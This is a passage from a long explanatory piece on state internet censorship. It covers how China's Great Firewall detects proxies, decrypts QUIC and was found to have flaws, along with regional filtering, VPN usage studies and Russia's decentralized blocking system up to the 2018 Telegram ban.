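The filter treats any traffic it does not exempt as a proxy. The first exemption is a test for randomness that takes little computation. A byte has eight bits, and in random data each bit is as likely to be 1 as 0, so the average is four 1s per byte. The filter exempts packets whose average is far from four. In a random packet of 50 bytes, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.2, and the test exempts about three such packets in a thousand. Most ordinary traffic is far from four. The opening message that Google's Chrome browser sends over TLS averages 1.56, largely because it contains long runs of zeros.

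The researchers found these rules by elimination. They sent 256 messages from Beijing to a server in San Francisco, each consisting of one byte value repeated 100 times. Forty triggered a block, and all 40 used byte values with exactly four bits set to 1. The other 30 byte values with four bits set to 1 got through. All 30 were printable characters, which led the researchers to look for exemptions for text. Because the filter acted on only about a quarter of the connections it could have blocked, they tried each message up to 25 times before concluding that it was exempt. At that rate, a message that met the blocking rules would pass all 25 trials by chance about once in 2,000.

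After a match, the filter dropped everything the user sent to that address and port for up to three minutes. In more than 99 percent of the tests, it did so without sending a probe first.

Such a crude rule blocks some innocent traffic. When Wu and colleagues ran their reconstruction on live traffic at the University of Colorado, it would have blocked about 0.6 percent of all connections, which is a large number across a whole country. The censor evidently wanted to limit such blocking, since it restricted the rule to a quarter of connections and to foreign data centres where people often rent proxies. The rule covered only about 2 percent of the 5.5 million foreign addresses that the group tested. The 0.6 percent estimate comes from an American campus, and Chinese traffic may differ. For example, the exemptions for text did not cover Chinese, and the filter blocked test messages made up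 of Chinese characters.

In slides for a talk of the same title, Wu says this blocking stopped on 15 March 2023, two days after the close of the legislative session that gave Xi Jinping a third term as president. Wu also lists other changes in the filter alongside political events. The censors may accept more collateral blocking when the leadership feels vulnerable, but this measure lasted 16 months, far longer than any one meeting.

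### Decrypting QUIC

QUIC, a newer protocol that Google first developed, carries web traffic faster than TLS does on its own. Cloudflare estimated that it accounted for more than 30 percent of web requests by 2024. QUIC encrypts even the opening message, which includes the server name. But the two computers have not yet agreed on a secret key, so the sender derives the key from a number sent unencrypted in the same packet. Anyone who sees the packet can derive the same key and read the name, although doing so takes extra computation.

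China began decrypting QUIC connections to censor them on 7 April 2024. *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, by Zohaib, Zao and colleagues, reconstructs the procedure using seven machines in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou and six abroad. The filter first ignores any packet whose source port is not higher than its destination port. This excludes most traffic from servers to users, because users' computers normally pick high port numbers and servers use low ones. The filter then ignores all but the first packet of each exchange. If that packet opens a QUIC connection, the filter decrypts it and checks the server name against a blocklist. After a match, it drops everything the user sends to that server and port for three minutes.

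On an American campus network, the port check would have let the filter skip 70 percent of UDP packets, the broader type that includes QUIC, while still inspecting 92 percent of QUIC opening packets.

In the experiments, the packet with the banned name always reached the researchers' server. Blocking began afterwards, within a second in over 90 percent of cases but occasionally after more than seven seconds. The filter therefore seems to read a copy of the traffic, as the 2006 equipment did, and then signal a device in the path to discard packets. It sits at the same points in the network as the DNS filter.

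Between October 2024 and January 2025 the group tested nearly 7 million domain names and found 58,207 that the QUIC filter blocked at some point. The filters for DNS, unencrypted web requests and HTTPS each blocked more than 100,000 of the names tested. A third of the names on the QUIC list belonged to sites that do not support QUIC, and the researchers could not explain why. Browsers usually try an ordinary HTTPS connection first, so for websites the QUIC filter is mostly a backup to the HTTPS filter. It matters more for VPNs that use QUIC, such as Cloudflare's WARP, whose start-up address was on the list.

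Researchers disagree about whether China was the first country to do this. Zohaib and colleagues think it was, and report that Russia's state-controlled filters blocked one version of QUIC entirely in 2022. UPB SysSec, a second research group that noticed the Chinese filtering in January 2025, says in *China Extended its SNI Censorship to QUIC* that the Russian equipment could already extract the site's name.

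### Overload and forged requests

China's QUIC filter blocks a smaller share of banned connections when it has more traffic to decrypt. The share was highest in the early morning, when China's networks are quiet, and lowest during the day. Zohaib and colleagues tested whether load was the cause by sending extra QUIC opening packets past the filter from a machine in Michigan, at up to 1.5 million a second. They set these packets to expire before reaching anyone's computer. As the rate rose, more of the group's own banned connections got through. The same volume of random data had no such effect, and uncensored traffic on the same route still arrived normally, so the bottleneck was the filter's decryption, not the network link.

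A second flaw lets attackers use the filter against uninvolved people. An attacker can easily put someone else's address on a QUIC opening packet. If the packet contains a banned name, the filter blocks traffic between that address and the server for three minutes, and the attacker can repeat this indefinitely. The researchers tested the attack on their own machines, one in each of 32 Amazon regions outside China and one in Guangzhou. They largely cut off 17 of the 32 and disrupted seven more. The other eight were unaffected, probably because their traffic took other routes. The researchers warn that a larger attack could cut China off from the world's DNS servers.

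The group notified China's national computer emergency centre, where Fang Binxing had once worked. According to GFW Report's *The Great Firewall of China Has Evolved its QUIC Censorship Capabilities* (2025), it also notified Fang. A poster by Zohaib and colleagues records several visits to the private web page that described the flaw, but no reply. The filter later stopped reacting to QUIC packets coming into China, which prevented the attack from abroad but not from inside the country.

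A defence that leaves the filter in place is hard to design. The filter could wait for the server's answer before acting, but it would then have to keep a record of every exchange, and the answer may return by a route the filter doesn't monitor.

The DNS filter had a different kind of flaw, which Fan, Sippe and colleagues described in *Wallbleed* (2025). A DNS query states the length of each part of the name it contains. The filter's software did not check that figure, so a query with a false length made it copy whatever lay next in its memory into the forged answer. Anyone who sent such a query could receive up to 125 bytes per answer, including fragments of other people's traffic that had recently passed through the filter. For more than two years, beginning in October 2021, the researchers used the leaked data to study equipment that outsiders could not inspect. The operators patched the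 flaw incorrectly in November 2023 and fixed it fully in March 2024.

### The Great Cannon

Those were accidents, but in March 2015 China deliberately used its control of the gateways to attack GreatFire, an activist group that publishes copies of sites blocked in China, and GitHub, an American software-sharing site that hosted some of GreatFire's pages. Marczak, Weaver and colleagues analysed the system behind the attack that year and named it the Great Cannon. Wu and colleagues note that it appears to be separate from the filters for websites and proxies.

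Many websites outside mainland China loaded small scripts from servers of the Chinese search company Baidu, to count visitors or show advertisements. When a foreign visitor's browser requested one of these scripts, the request crossed China's border. The Great Cannon let nearly all of these requests pass, but answered fewer than 2 percent with a different script, which made the browser repeatedly request pages from the targets. The targets received a flood of traffic from ordinary people around the world, who noticed nothing.

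Unlike the 2006 filter, which could only add forged packets to a connection, the Great Cannon could also hold back the real ones and so replace what a server sent. This worked only on unencrypted scripts, because a browser rejects a page altered in transit under HTTPS. The spread of encryption has therefore weakened the Great Cannon, but has also led the censors to build more elaborate filters.

### Henan builds its own wall

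In August 2023 users in Henan, China's third most populous province, began reporting that they could not open sites that worked elsewhere in the country. Researchers had long described Chinese censorship as uniform, with one set of policies and one kind of equipment at the national border.

In July 2024, Wu and colleagues tested whether and where this was happening. They rented two servers in each of seven Chinese cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Chongqing, Guangzhou, Nanjing, Chengdu and Henan's capital, Zhengzhou) and more in Seattle, San Francisco and Singapore, and sent the 10,000 names between them. Connections from the first six cities to other places in China were not blocked. Connections from Zhengzhou to other Chinese cities were blocked for 122 names on average. The number rose to 594 for connections from Zhengzhou to servers abroad, which had to pass both filters.

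Several details indicated that the Henan filter ran on separate equipment from the national one. It sent one reset, to the user only, with an unusual ten-byte message attached, while the national filter sends resets to both sides. It was also nearer, with resets arriving after 2.8 milliseconds on average, compared with 18 for the national filter. The group sent packets that expired after a set number of routers, and placed the Henan filter at the fifth router from their machine, inside China Unicom's provincial network. The national filter was at the seventh, in the carrier's backbone.

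The researchers then followed both blocklists from November 2023 to March 2025, with a seven-month gap in 2024. They tested the million most popular domains every day and 227 million others every week.

| | Henan filter | National filter |
|---|---|---|
| Popular domains blocked at least once | 175,925 | 25,441 |
| Domains blocked at least once, weekly test | 4,196,532 | 741,542 |
| Median time on the list | 21 days | 256 days (the whole period) |
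| Largest category | Business (27%) | Pornography (29%) |

At some points the Henan list was ten times as long as the national one. Much of the difference came from broad rules that lasted only days or weeks. On 19 January 2024, and again on 1 and 2 February, Henan blocked all 5,334 names the group tested that ended in .com.au, the ending most Australian businesses use. For parts of February and March it also blocked names ending in .co.za and .org.uk. It blocked the sites of many American state governments, which the national filter did not. Only 479,247 names appeared on both lists in the weekly test, so Henan was doing more than enforcing the national list locally.

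The Henan equipment was also worse because it ignored every packet whose header, the block of control information at the front, was longer than the minimum. On an American campus network, only 19 percent of TLS packets had a minimum-length header, so Wu and colleagues estimate that the filter caught about a fifth of its targets. Header lengths in Henan could be different, so this figure is a guess. The filter stayed in service for well over a year, which suggests that nobody was checking it closely.

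Nobody has established who ordered the Henan filter. The researchers point to the many business and economic sites on its blocklist and to the province's 2022 protests over frozen bank deposits, which could mean that a local government ordered it in response to an embarrassment there. It could also be a trial that Beijing approved. The researchers' machines in Henan were all on China Unicom's network, and users report that China Mobile's filter in the province behaves differently. If the filters do differ, the carriers may have received the same instruction and each built its own equipment, which is closer to how Russia and India have censored the internet than to how China's system is usually described.

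The lack of blocking in the other six cities is limited evidence, because the group tested only TLS, from the data centre of a single cloud company. Nobody can detect a filter like Henan's from abroad, because it ignores traffic coming into the province. Central ownership of the backbone gave Beijing control of traffic at the national border, but it evidently doesn't prevent a province from adding its own filter.

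### Seventy-four minutes in August 2025

From about 00:34 to 01:48 Beijing time on 20 August 2025, China lost most of its encrypted web connections to the rest of the world. Equipment at the border sent forged resets to every connection on port 443, the port that HTTPS uses. *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* (Wu, 2025) describes tests run from a server in Beijing during the block. The resets came as soon as two computers began to connect, before either had sent a site's name, so no blocklist was involved. Other common ports, including those for unencrypted web pages and remote logins, worked normally.

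Cloudflare saw the same event on its own network, where traffic from China fell by 25 percent and the share of connections that broke off at the start rose from 39 to 78 percent. CircleID's *China Temporarily Cuts Itself Off from the Global Internet* reports that the block also interrupted Apple and Tesla services that depend on servers abroad.

Each part of the filter forges resets slightly differently, so Wu tried to identify the device by sending banned names along the same route after the block ended and comparing the resets with those of 20 August. The closest known device sends three identical resets. The 20 August resets also came in threes, but their values rose by one from each reset to the next. Wu concludes that the device was either new or a known one in an unfamiliar or faulty configuration.

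According to CircleID, some observers saw the block as a test of China's ability to isolate itself. The timing fits, since most of the country was asleep, and a government preparing for a crisis might well want to cut off foreign websites while leaving other services running. But TechRadar's *China cut itself off from the global internet for an hour* (2025) found no political event that coincided with the block. A faulty rule on newly installed equipment would have looked exactly the same, and engineers often install equipment at night too. A mistake seems more likely, but only because it requires fewer assumptions.

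A third theory links the Chinese block to a large outage in Pakistan the same night. Slashdot's *China Isolates Itself From Worldwide Web For Over an Hour*, summarising a report in The Register, raises the possibility that shared firewall technology connects the two. Slashdot and TechRadar both put the Pakistani outage hours before the Chinese one, but Cloudflare recorded it starting only 24 minutes earlier, which makes the coincidence more striking. However, the two failures were different in kind. The Pakistani carrier PTCL lost about 90 percent of its traffic, and press reports blamed a fault in its fibre network. Such a fault would affect traffic on every port, not just the one that China blocked.

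A single rule, whether faulty or experimental, broke nearly all encrypted web connections between China and other countries. Few other large countries have a network border where one rule could do that.

### A filter for sale

It was plausible that Pakistan shared technology with the Great Firewall. In September 2025 someone leaked more than 500 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company whose chief scientist is Fang Binxing, and from a research laboratory that works with it. The files included source code, work records and internal messages. In the files, Geedge's foreign customers are Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country that analysts have not identified.

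The security company DomainTools went through more than 7,000 of the files. Its *Inside the Great Firewall Part 2* (2025) describes the main product, a modular system known as TSG that is made for export. Its core is deep packet inspection, which examines the contents and pattern of traffic as well as its addresses. TSG can also act as a proxy, taking over a user's connection and reading the data before passing it on. It can even decrypt TLS connections this way, but that normally works only if the user's device accepts a certificate from the interceptor, so a state has to persuade or compel people to install one. Operators set the rules centrally, and the equipment enforces them wherever it is installed.

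A government that buys such a system avoids China's two decades of trial and error. It also doesn't need many experts of its own, because it can order a block from a control panel and leave the packet-level work to the supplier.

The company also had customers inside China, including authorities in Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu, which makes Henan look less like an isolated case. Wu and colleagues found no regional filter in Jiangsu's capital in 2024, but their test would have missed a system that was still under construction, or one that monitored something other than TLS from one cloud company.

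The equipment can inspect only the traffic that passes through it, so a buyer must still install it at every carrier with a foreign link and have the power to make those carriers accept it. China had secured that power in 1996 by allowing only a few such carriers and owning them all.

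## How far China's controls change what people can reach

The state owns every carrier on China's border, but some people still get past the filter there. Anyone with a little patience can rent a VPN or similar tool for a few dollars a month, and the authorities have mostly left the customers alone. How well the filter works therefore depends on how many people bother to get around it.

### A tax on information

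The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that few people bother to get around the controls, and that this suits the government better than a perfect barrier would. *Censored* (Roberts, 2018) divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishing people for what they read or write, friction means making information slower, more expensive or more awkward to get, and flooding means burying it under distracting posts.

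Roberts compares friction to a tax. People have far more to read than they have time for, so a little extra effort or expense sends most of them to something else. To open a blocked news site, a reader in China must find a VPN, pay for it, perhaps follow instructions in a foreign language, and put up with a connection that keeps failing, while a Chinese site opens at once. The effect depends on how badly people want the blocked material and whether they can find a substitute. VPN use should therefore be low in ordinary times and rise sharply in a crisis.

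Fear has a drawback for the censor, because people learn from a threat what the government wants to hide. In one of Roberts's experiments, people who saw a block page instead of an article were more likely to keep looking for information on its subject, and afterwards less likely to support internet regulation. Roberts also compared pairs of similar social media posts, one of which the censors had deleted. People whose posts were deleted were more likely to keep posting on the topic. Roberts found that the government therefore aimed its threats mainly at journalists, activists and entertainers, and relied on friction for everyone else.

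In a 2015 survey of urban residents, 60 percent had used the internet, and 52 percent of those knew that the filter existed and that there were ways around it. Only 5 percent of all respondents, or about one in six of those who knew, had ever used one. Most of the rest said they didn't know how or had no reason to, and few mentioned fear. This fits Roberts's argument, but people who are afraid may not admit it to a stranger. Those who said they had no reason to might also not read foreign news even if it took no effort to reach.

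### Free access for Beijing students

The economists Chen and Yang tested that possibility in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019) by offering students a free tool to get round the filter. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, telling them only that the project was a study of students' beliefs and behaviour. They set aside 331 students who already used such a tool and offered a random two-thirds of the other 1,476 a fast commercial one, worth $25 a month, free for 18 months. They also randomly chose two-thirds of the students, both with and without the tool, to receive four months of encouragement to read foreign news. The tool logged the foreign sites users visited, and 1,372 students completed the last survey in April 2017.

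Only 55 percent of the students who got free access to the tool without encouragement ever activated it, despite repeated reminders. Of the other students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service at the same time, 86 percent activated it within a week. Active users of the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5 percent of them visited foreign news sites more than twice a week.

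The encouragement began with two months of newsletters that introduced the students to blocked news sites, with little effect. Quizzes then paid $2.50 for answers the students could find on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Encouraged students were 14 percentage points more likely to activate the tool, and during the quizzes they spent 5.6 minutes a week on the newspaper's site, up from almost nothing. They kept reading after the payments stopped. At the end, about 23 percent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access.

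The reading changed what the students knew and thought. A summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, reports that these students were 42 percent more likely than unexposed students to know about protests such as those in Hong Kong in 2014. Their trust in the government was 21 percent lower, and they were 64 percent more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. Chen and Yang found no change in the students' willingness to protest.

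Price was evidently not the main thing keeping these students from foreign news. Fear probably wasn't either, since a few dollars would be unlikely to persuade someone who expected punishment. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated what the foreign press could tell them. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang suggested that growing up with a filtered internet may have kept their demand for foreign news low. This adds to Roberts's account, because readers who don't know what they are missing have no reason to spend even a little time or money to get it.

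The students' knowledge did not spread far. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question on it correctly. Chen and Yang used this figure in a simple model of the student population. In the model, giving many more students free access made little difference to what the population knew, but giving everyone both free access and encouragement informed nearly all of them.

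Most participants attended one of China's top universities, so they may have been more curious than other people, or more content with the existing order. The logs did not record what they searched for on Google or watched on YouTube, where some may have come across politics. Even if they were following politics there, they did not spend more time on foreign sites when sensitive news broke.

### The Instagram block of 2014

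Unlike the Beijing students, who had no habit of reading foreign news, Instagram's users in China already had a habit of using the service. China suddenly blocked the photo-sharing service on 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) studied the effect using posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Their sample contained an average of 6,368 users a day before the block and 3,376 after it. The difficulty of getting around the block drove away nearly half of them, but the other 53 percent must have found a way.

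Many people seem to have found a way around the block that day. VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. People with a VPN could also open sites that China had blocked for years, including Twitter. The number of new Twitter accounts posting from the mainland rose by more than 600 percent on the day of the block. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but by their second day they mentioned Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect", because people who wanted only their photographs back also gained access to other blocked sites.

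Twitter sign-ups did not jump when the protests began, and they did not jump in Hong Kong at all, which suggests that the protests themselves did not send people to Twitter. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram, but this number is less certain because it depends on guesses about how many had used it before and how many tagged their posts.

Sudden events, like sudden blocks, can send people rushing to VPNs. Stanford FSI's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, a report on a 2020 talk, mentions a similar rise in VPN downloads after the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin. A censor can avoid some of these rushes by blocking a foreign service before people depend on it and having a domestic replacement ready.

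### Platforms, app stores and penalties

The border filter cannot remove posts that people in China share with each other on Chinese services, so China makes the companies remove them. The law puts duties on domestic platforms and internet providers, and a company that lets banned material through risks its business. Chen and Yang describe how news outlets censor themselves or follow orders from the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. The microblogging service Weibo and the messaging service WeChat filter keywords and delete posts later. This takes staff as well as software, and Roberts found that sensitive posts from a Friday tended to stay up longer because fewer moderators worked at the weekend.

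Platforms can also silence a person altogether, which a network filter cannot easily do. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reports that Weibo permanently banned Zhou Xiaoxuan, who had publicly accused a state television host of sexual harassment.

Foreign companies may keep servers in China only if they obey its rules on censorship and data storage. Many stay out, so their traffic has to cross the border, where the state can block it. Chinese services then take over the market. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) reports that the five most popular domestic services in Xinjiang had 25 times as many users as the five most popular foreign ones on a list of sensitive apps, and carried 1,000 times as much data.

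The government can also order app stores to remove an app, which for most phone owners has the same effect as blocking it. Businesses that need foreign services may use state-approved VPNs, but the authorities can see which sites their staff visit. This exception lets the government act against other VPNs without cutting companies off from their foreign suppliers and customers.

Until recently the state seldom punished people just for using an unapproved VPN. In January 2016, nationalists used VPNs to reach Facebook and flood it with comments against Taiwanese independence, and the official press praised them. According to OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, a 2017 crackdown mainly targeted people who sold or ran VPN services, and penalties for ordinary users remained rare and scattered.

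Universities took a harder line in autumn 2026. In September, the mathematics school at Harbin Engineering University formally warned 20 students for using VPNs to reach the foreign internet. All were first offenders, and the school found no sign that they had spread harmful material or made money from it. In November, the Communication University of China published three cases involving its staff. In one, the police had detained a teacher for translating and distributing foreign religious material, which goes well beyond reading a foreign site, and the university then dismissed the teacher.

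Other universities issued threats in October, around the time of a major Communist Party meeting. The Indian news agency IANS, citing the Myanmar outlet Mizzima News, reports that Central South University called students to meetings, asked them to sign a notice and urged them to report violations. Northwest University said it would detect and restrict connections that bypassed the filter. Wanbei Health Vocational College warned of possible prosecution. HRIC also describes a product document circulating online for a system that identifies students and teachers who visit foreign sites from a campus network.

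Universities are an obvious place for such a campaign because the VPN users in Roberts's data were mostly under 36 and educated. No one has measured whether the warnings reduced VPN use. If Roberts is right about fear, the warnings may also have led some students to consider using a VPN for the first time.

### Chinese government sites that foreigners cannot open

Some of China's barriers now keep people outside the mainland from reaching Chinese websites. For *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (2026), Brussee tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites in November 2025 through home internet connections in 14 places. The share of sites that opened was 91 percent from Shanghai, about 65 percent from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and between 47 and 50 percent from the other places tested, including the United States, Germany, Nigeria and Brazil.

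Deliberate blocking explains only part of this. In up to 10 percent of attempts, the site's operators had evidently blocked foreign visitors, a practice called geoblocking. Usually the server refused requests from abroad. In other cases the site's DNS records were available only to resolvers inside China. Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign visitors since October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court has done so on its Chinese-language site since September 2023.

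Another 38 to 40 percent of attempts from abroad timed out. Brussee traced one of them from the Netherlands. It reached China quickly, then passed back and forth between routers there without reaching the server. This looks like the result of a poor network, although filtering equipment can cause the same symptom.

Brussee thinks local officials block foreign visitors to government websites because of how Beijing assesses those sites. Inspectors automatically fail a website that leaks state secrets, and in 2022 the State Council warned that outsiders could uncover secrets by combining published data. A United Nations report that year had drawn on Chinese government websites for evidence of abuses in Xinjiang. Inspectors also require pages to load within 15 seconds, but they don't have to test this from abroad. Officials therefore have a reason to block foreign visitors and little reason to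 fix slow connections from abroad. Brussee calls this evidence circumstantial. The uneven pattern of blocking makes a single national order unlikely.

Some private databases have also restricted foreign access, for instance by requiring a Chinese phone number, which a user can normally get only with identity papers. A geoblock is easier to get around because a foreign reader can use a proxy in China, as Brussee did in Shanghai, so geoblocking also works mainly as friction.

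### How many people get round the filter

Estimates of VPN use in China have ranged from 3 to 30 percent of internet users, in large part because they measure different things.

| Group | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users, from a 2010 study that Chen and Yang cite | Regularly bought a tool | 3% |
| Urban residents, 2015 (Roberts) | Had ever got round the filter | 5% |
| Participants at a top Beijing university, 2015 (Chen and Yang) | Already used a tool | 22% |
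| Participants at a lower-ranked Beijing university, 2015 (Chen and Yang) | Already used a tool | 3.4% |
| Xinjiang residents, 2023 (Batke and Edelson) | Used a VPN on a given day, low estimate | 0.4% |

Someone who tried a VPN once in 2012 counts in a survey of people who have ever used one, but not in a count of daily users. The share also depends on who is in the sample. Leaving out people who had never been online raises Roberts's figure from 5 percent of urban residents to about 8 percent. The highest national estimate, 30 percent, is hard to believe, at least for 2015, because it would mean that internet users were on average more likely to have a VPN than students at what Chen and Yang describe as the country's most liberal university.

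On two of Xinjiang's three main carriers, traffic to and from foreign countries averaged just over 4 percent of all traffic crossing the region's borders from January to July 2023, and never reached 6 percent. Batke and Edelson based this figure on network records rather than people's answers. They used weekly reports in files leaked from Geedge Networks, which had monitored the region's traffic in a field trial.

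The reports do not give the number of VPN users, so Batke and Edelson estimated a range. For the lower limit, they used Google, which had the most visitors of the foreign services that Geedge tracked, with about 48,000 separate addresses connecting on an average day. They doubled this to allow for missing traffic and rounded it up to 100,000 people, or 0.4 percent of the population. For the upper limit, they assumed that all the traffic that went abroad, 4 percent of the total, had travelled by VPN to banned sites. They concluded that the share of people using VPNs was in the low single digits, and probably still below 10 percent in the rest of China.

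Neither limit is firm. The average Google visitor exchanged only 1.7 megabytes, less than a search normally takes, so many of the 48,000 probably never got a working connection. The 4 percent figure may understate the share of people using VPNs, because it measures traffic, and someone who uses a VPN only for messages adds very little. Geedge also could not see which sites people reached through unapproved VPNs. And Xinjiang is the most heavily policed region in China, where people have been severely punished just for having WhatsApp, a foreign messaging app, on their phones.

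The upper limit may also be too low because of how people now get round the filter. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 3,431 underground proxy services in operation, which Chinese users call airports. A customer typically connects to a machine inside China, which passes the traffic abroad, reportedly over a leased private line. If people in Xinjiang used such a service, their traffic would have appeared in Geedge's reports as traffic to another Chinese province, and the 4 percent would not have included it.

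Habib and colleagues also surveyed 1,667 people who regularly got round the filter, 55 percent of whom used airports. The survey included only people who already got round the filter, so it doesn't measure how common the practice is. Those who relied on airports alone paid little, a median of $2.80 a month, but they faced frequent government takedowns and the risk of trusting an unknown operator with their payment details. Some airports also censor their customers. Of 15 that the group tested, 12 blocked Falun Gong sites and nine blocked overseas news outlets.

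The number of people who get round the filter is uncertain, but every credible estimate puts them in a small minority. Hobbs and Roberts made a rough comparison for 2014, when Twitter was open in Hong Kong and blocked on the mainland. About 1.7 percent of Hong Kong's internet users posted on Twitter each day, against 0.026 percent on the mainland, a 65-fold difference. Chinese alternatives such as Weibo account for part of that gap, but they are also part of China's system of control.

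Demand for blocked services has not disappeared. For three weeks in May and June 2023, WhatsApp traffic in Xinjiang rose suddenly, and the number of users grew by several orders of magnitude. Batke and Edelson suspect either a new tool that worked briefly or a technical change that let more traffic through. Even at its peak, WhatsApp made up only about 0.1 percent of the region's traffic.

China's controls greatly reduce the average person's use of foreign services, but leave gaps that determined people can find. This keeps most of the public away from foreign news, which spreads weakly even between roommates. Such controls would not be enough to keep out a computer file, because one person who obtained it could make perfect copies for everyone else.

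## Russia tries to block sites through thousands of private providers, 2012 to 2018

China could filter its foreign traffic at a few state carriers because it had set up that arrangement before most of its people went online. Russia's government took its first steps towards censoring the internet between 2012 and 2014. By then more than half the population was already online, according to Re: Russia's *Whitelists For Dark Times* (2025), and nobody had built the means of censorship into the network.

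### A network that grew from below

The first three Russian organisations received internet addresses from the European registry in 1995, according to RIPE NCC's *Russia Country Report* (2019). A large market followed, and competition kept prices low. Some providers began as small local networks, known in Russian as house networks. Ermoshina, Loveluck and Musiani (2021), in *A market of black boxes*, count 6,326 licensed providers in 2020, of which between 3,461 and 3,940 were active.

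Russia had 6,228 autonomous systems in 2019, more than twice as many as Germany, Britain or Poland. RIPE NCC suggests that this is partly because Russian organisations that got their addresses from a provider often took an autonomous system number as well, so that they could set their own routing and depend less on that provider. When a large company buys a small one, the small company's number usually stays in use, so the count somewhat overstates how many separate owners a censor would have to deal with.

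Many networks also controlled Russia's foreign links. RIPE NCC looked at the routes to about 32,000 blocks of Russian addresses from exchange points in Frankfurt and São Paulo. Most of these routes entered Russia through between five and ten networks, but about 1,000 other networks had some foreign connection of their own. Inside the country, networks could trade traffic at 33 exchange points by one Internet Society count, compared with a European average of seven.

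The security services could intercept traffic on this network long before anyone tried to filter it. A system called SORM, which began with telephones in 1995 and expanded to the internet in 1998, requires providers to buy and install interception equipment that the Federal Security Service (FSB) operates from its own terminal. The equipment copies and stores traffic for investigators but does not block it. Many small providers found it cheaper to pay fines of $400 to $660 than to buy the equipment, an early sign of how providers would treat expensive orders. Ermoshina and colleagues cite one estimate that SORM was missing or badly configured at 70 percent of providers.

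### One list, thousands of filters

In July 2012, after a winter of street protests over election irregularities, Russia passed a law creating a single national blocklist. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, has kept the list since that November. When it identifies a page with illegal content, it notifies the site's owner and hosting company. If the content is still there three days later, the site goes on the list and every provider in Russia must block it. At least eight state bodies, including the tax service and the consumer protection agency, can declare content illegal.

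Under the law, providers chose how to block sites and paid for it themselves. Some wrote their own scripts, and some bought one of at least 14 commercial products. Others bought traffic that a larger carrier had already filtered.

Many providers automated blocking by looking up each listed domain in the DNS and blocking the addresses it returned. But the owner of a domain decides which addresses the DNS returns. Maksim Moshkow, whose online library went on the list in 2012, added the Ministry of Justice's address to his own domain's record, and those providers blocked the ministry's website. In 2017 activists bought expired domains that were still on the list and used them to block other sites in the same way. Leonid Evdokimov, an engineer, used the flaw in May 2018 to spell "Digital Resistance" in Morse code on a public graph of blocked addresses. The number of expired domains on the list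 fell from 5,136 in April to 204 by the middle of May, and some of the people Ermoshina and colleagues interviewed complained that the activists had helped Roskomnadzor clean up its list.

Roskomnadzor also had to check whether thousands of providers were obeying. From December 2016 it gave them a device called Revizor, which sits on a provider's network, requests banned sites and reports any that open. Some providers identified Revizor's address and sent block pages only to that address. Others put Revizor on a small, filtered network and kept customers on a separate one with little or no filtering.

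### What providers actually blocked

The best measurement of this system is *Decentralized Control* (Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2020). Activists gave the researchers five leaked copies of the blocklist, each digitally signed by Roskomnadzor. The copy they tested, dated 24 April 2019, contained 132,798 domains, 324,695 individual IP addresses and 39 address ranges. They first tested the entries from 13 places outside Russia and removed those that did not respond, which left 98,098 domains and 121,025 addresses.

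The researchers then tested the list from six rented servers in Russian data centres and from 14 volunteers' home connections. When a request failed, they repeated it with changes to identify the kind of blocking. For example, they requested a banned site using an address for it obtained abroad. If this still brought up a block page, but a request without the site's name got through to the address that the DNS had returned inside Russia, the provider had to be reading names in the traffic. They also ran remote tests on 1,075 other machines in Russia. Together, the tests covered 361 autonomous systems, which held about 65 percent of the country's addresses.

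| | Data centres (6) | Homes (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Connections with over 90% of domains blocked | 4 | 9 |
| Connections with over 50% of addresses blocked | 4 | 1 |
| What the user usually saw | Varied: block page, reset or timeout | Block page citing the law or the list |

Even the most lenient home provider blocked 49 percent of the domains. Blocking methods varied considerably. One data centre's network reset connections, while two mostly let them time out. Three of the 20 connections tested showed signs of forged DNS answers. Home providers seldom blocked by IP address, perhaps to avoid blocking other sites at the same address or because their customers nearly always request sites by name.

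The remote tests found much less blocking, and half of one group of machines showed none. But each remote test could detect only some blocking methods. One checked for forged DNS answers, which most providers did not use, and the other used a port that many web filters ignore. The home results are probably closer to what ordinary Russians experienced, though they come from only 14 volunteers, recruited through activist groups, in a country with thousands of providers.

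Ramesh and colleagues concluded that a government could censor a network like Russia's nationwide, although not uniformly, with a list, a law and cheap commercial equipment. They had expected this to be too difficult and expensive. The uneven blocking also helped the censor, because a tool for getting round one provider's filter might not work for a neighbour who used a different provider.

The blocking had succeeded against websites that mostly stayed where they were. Two-thirds of the sites the group could classify were for gambling, and many were near-copies of one another with a different date in the name. Their owners evidently opened a new copy each time Roskomnadzor blocked the last one. In 2018 a much larger service responded to blocks in a similar way by changing its addresses, and it did so far faster.

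### Telegram moves into the cloud

Telegram, a messaging app that Pavel Durov and his brother Nikolai founded in 2013, had about 15 million users in Russia by April 2018. News outlets that Roskomnadzor had blocked still reached their readers through its public channels. In July 2017 the FSB used a 2016 surveillance law to demand the keys to decrypt users' messages. Telegram replied that it could not comply because the keys to its secret chats exist only on users' devices. After a fine and a failed lawsuit, a Moscow court ordered providers on 13 April 2018 to block the app at once (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2021, *The Telegram ban*).

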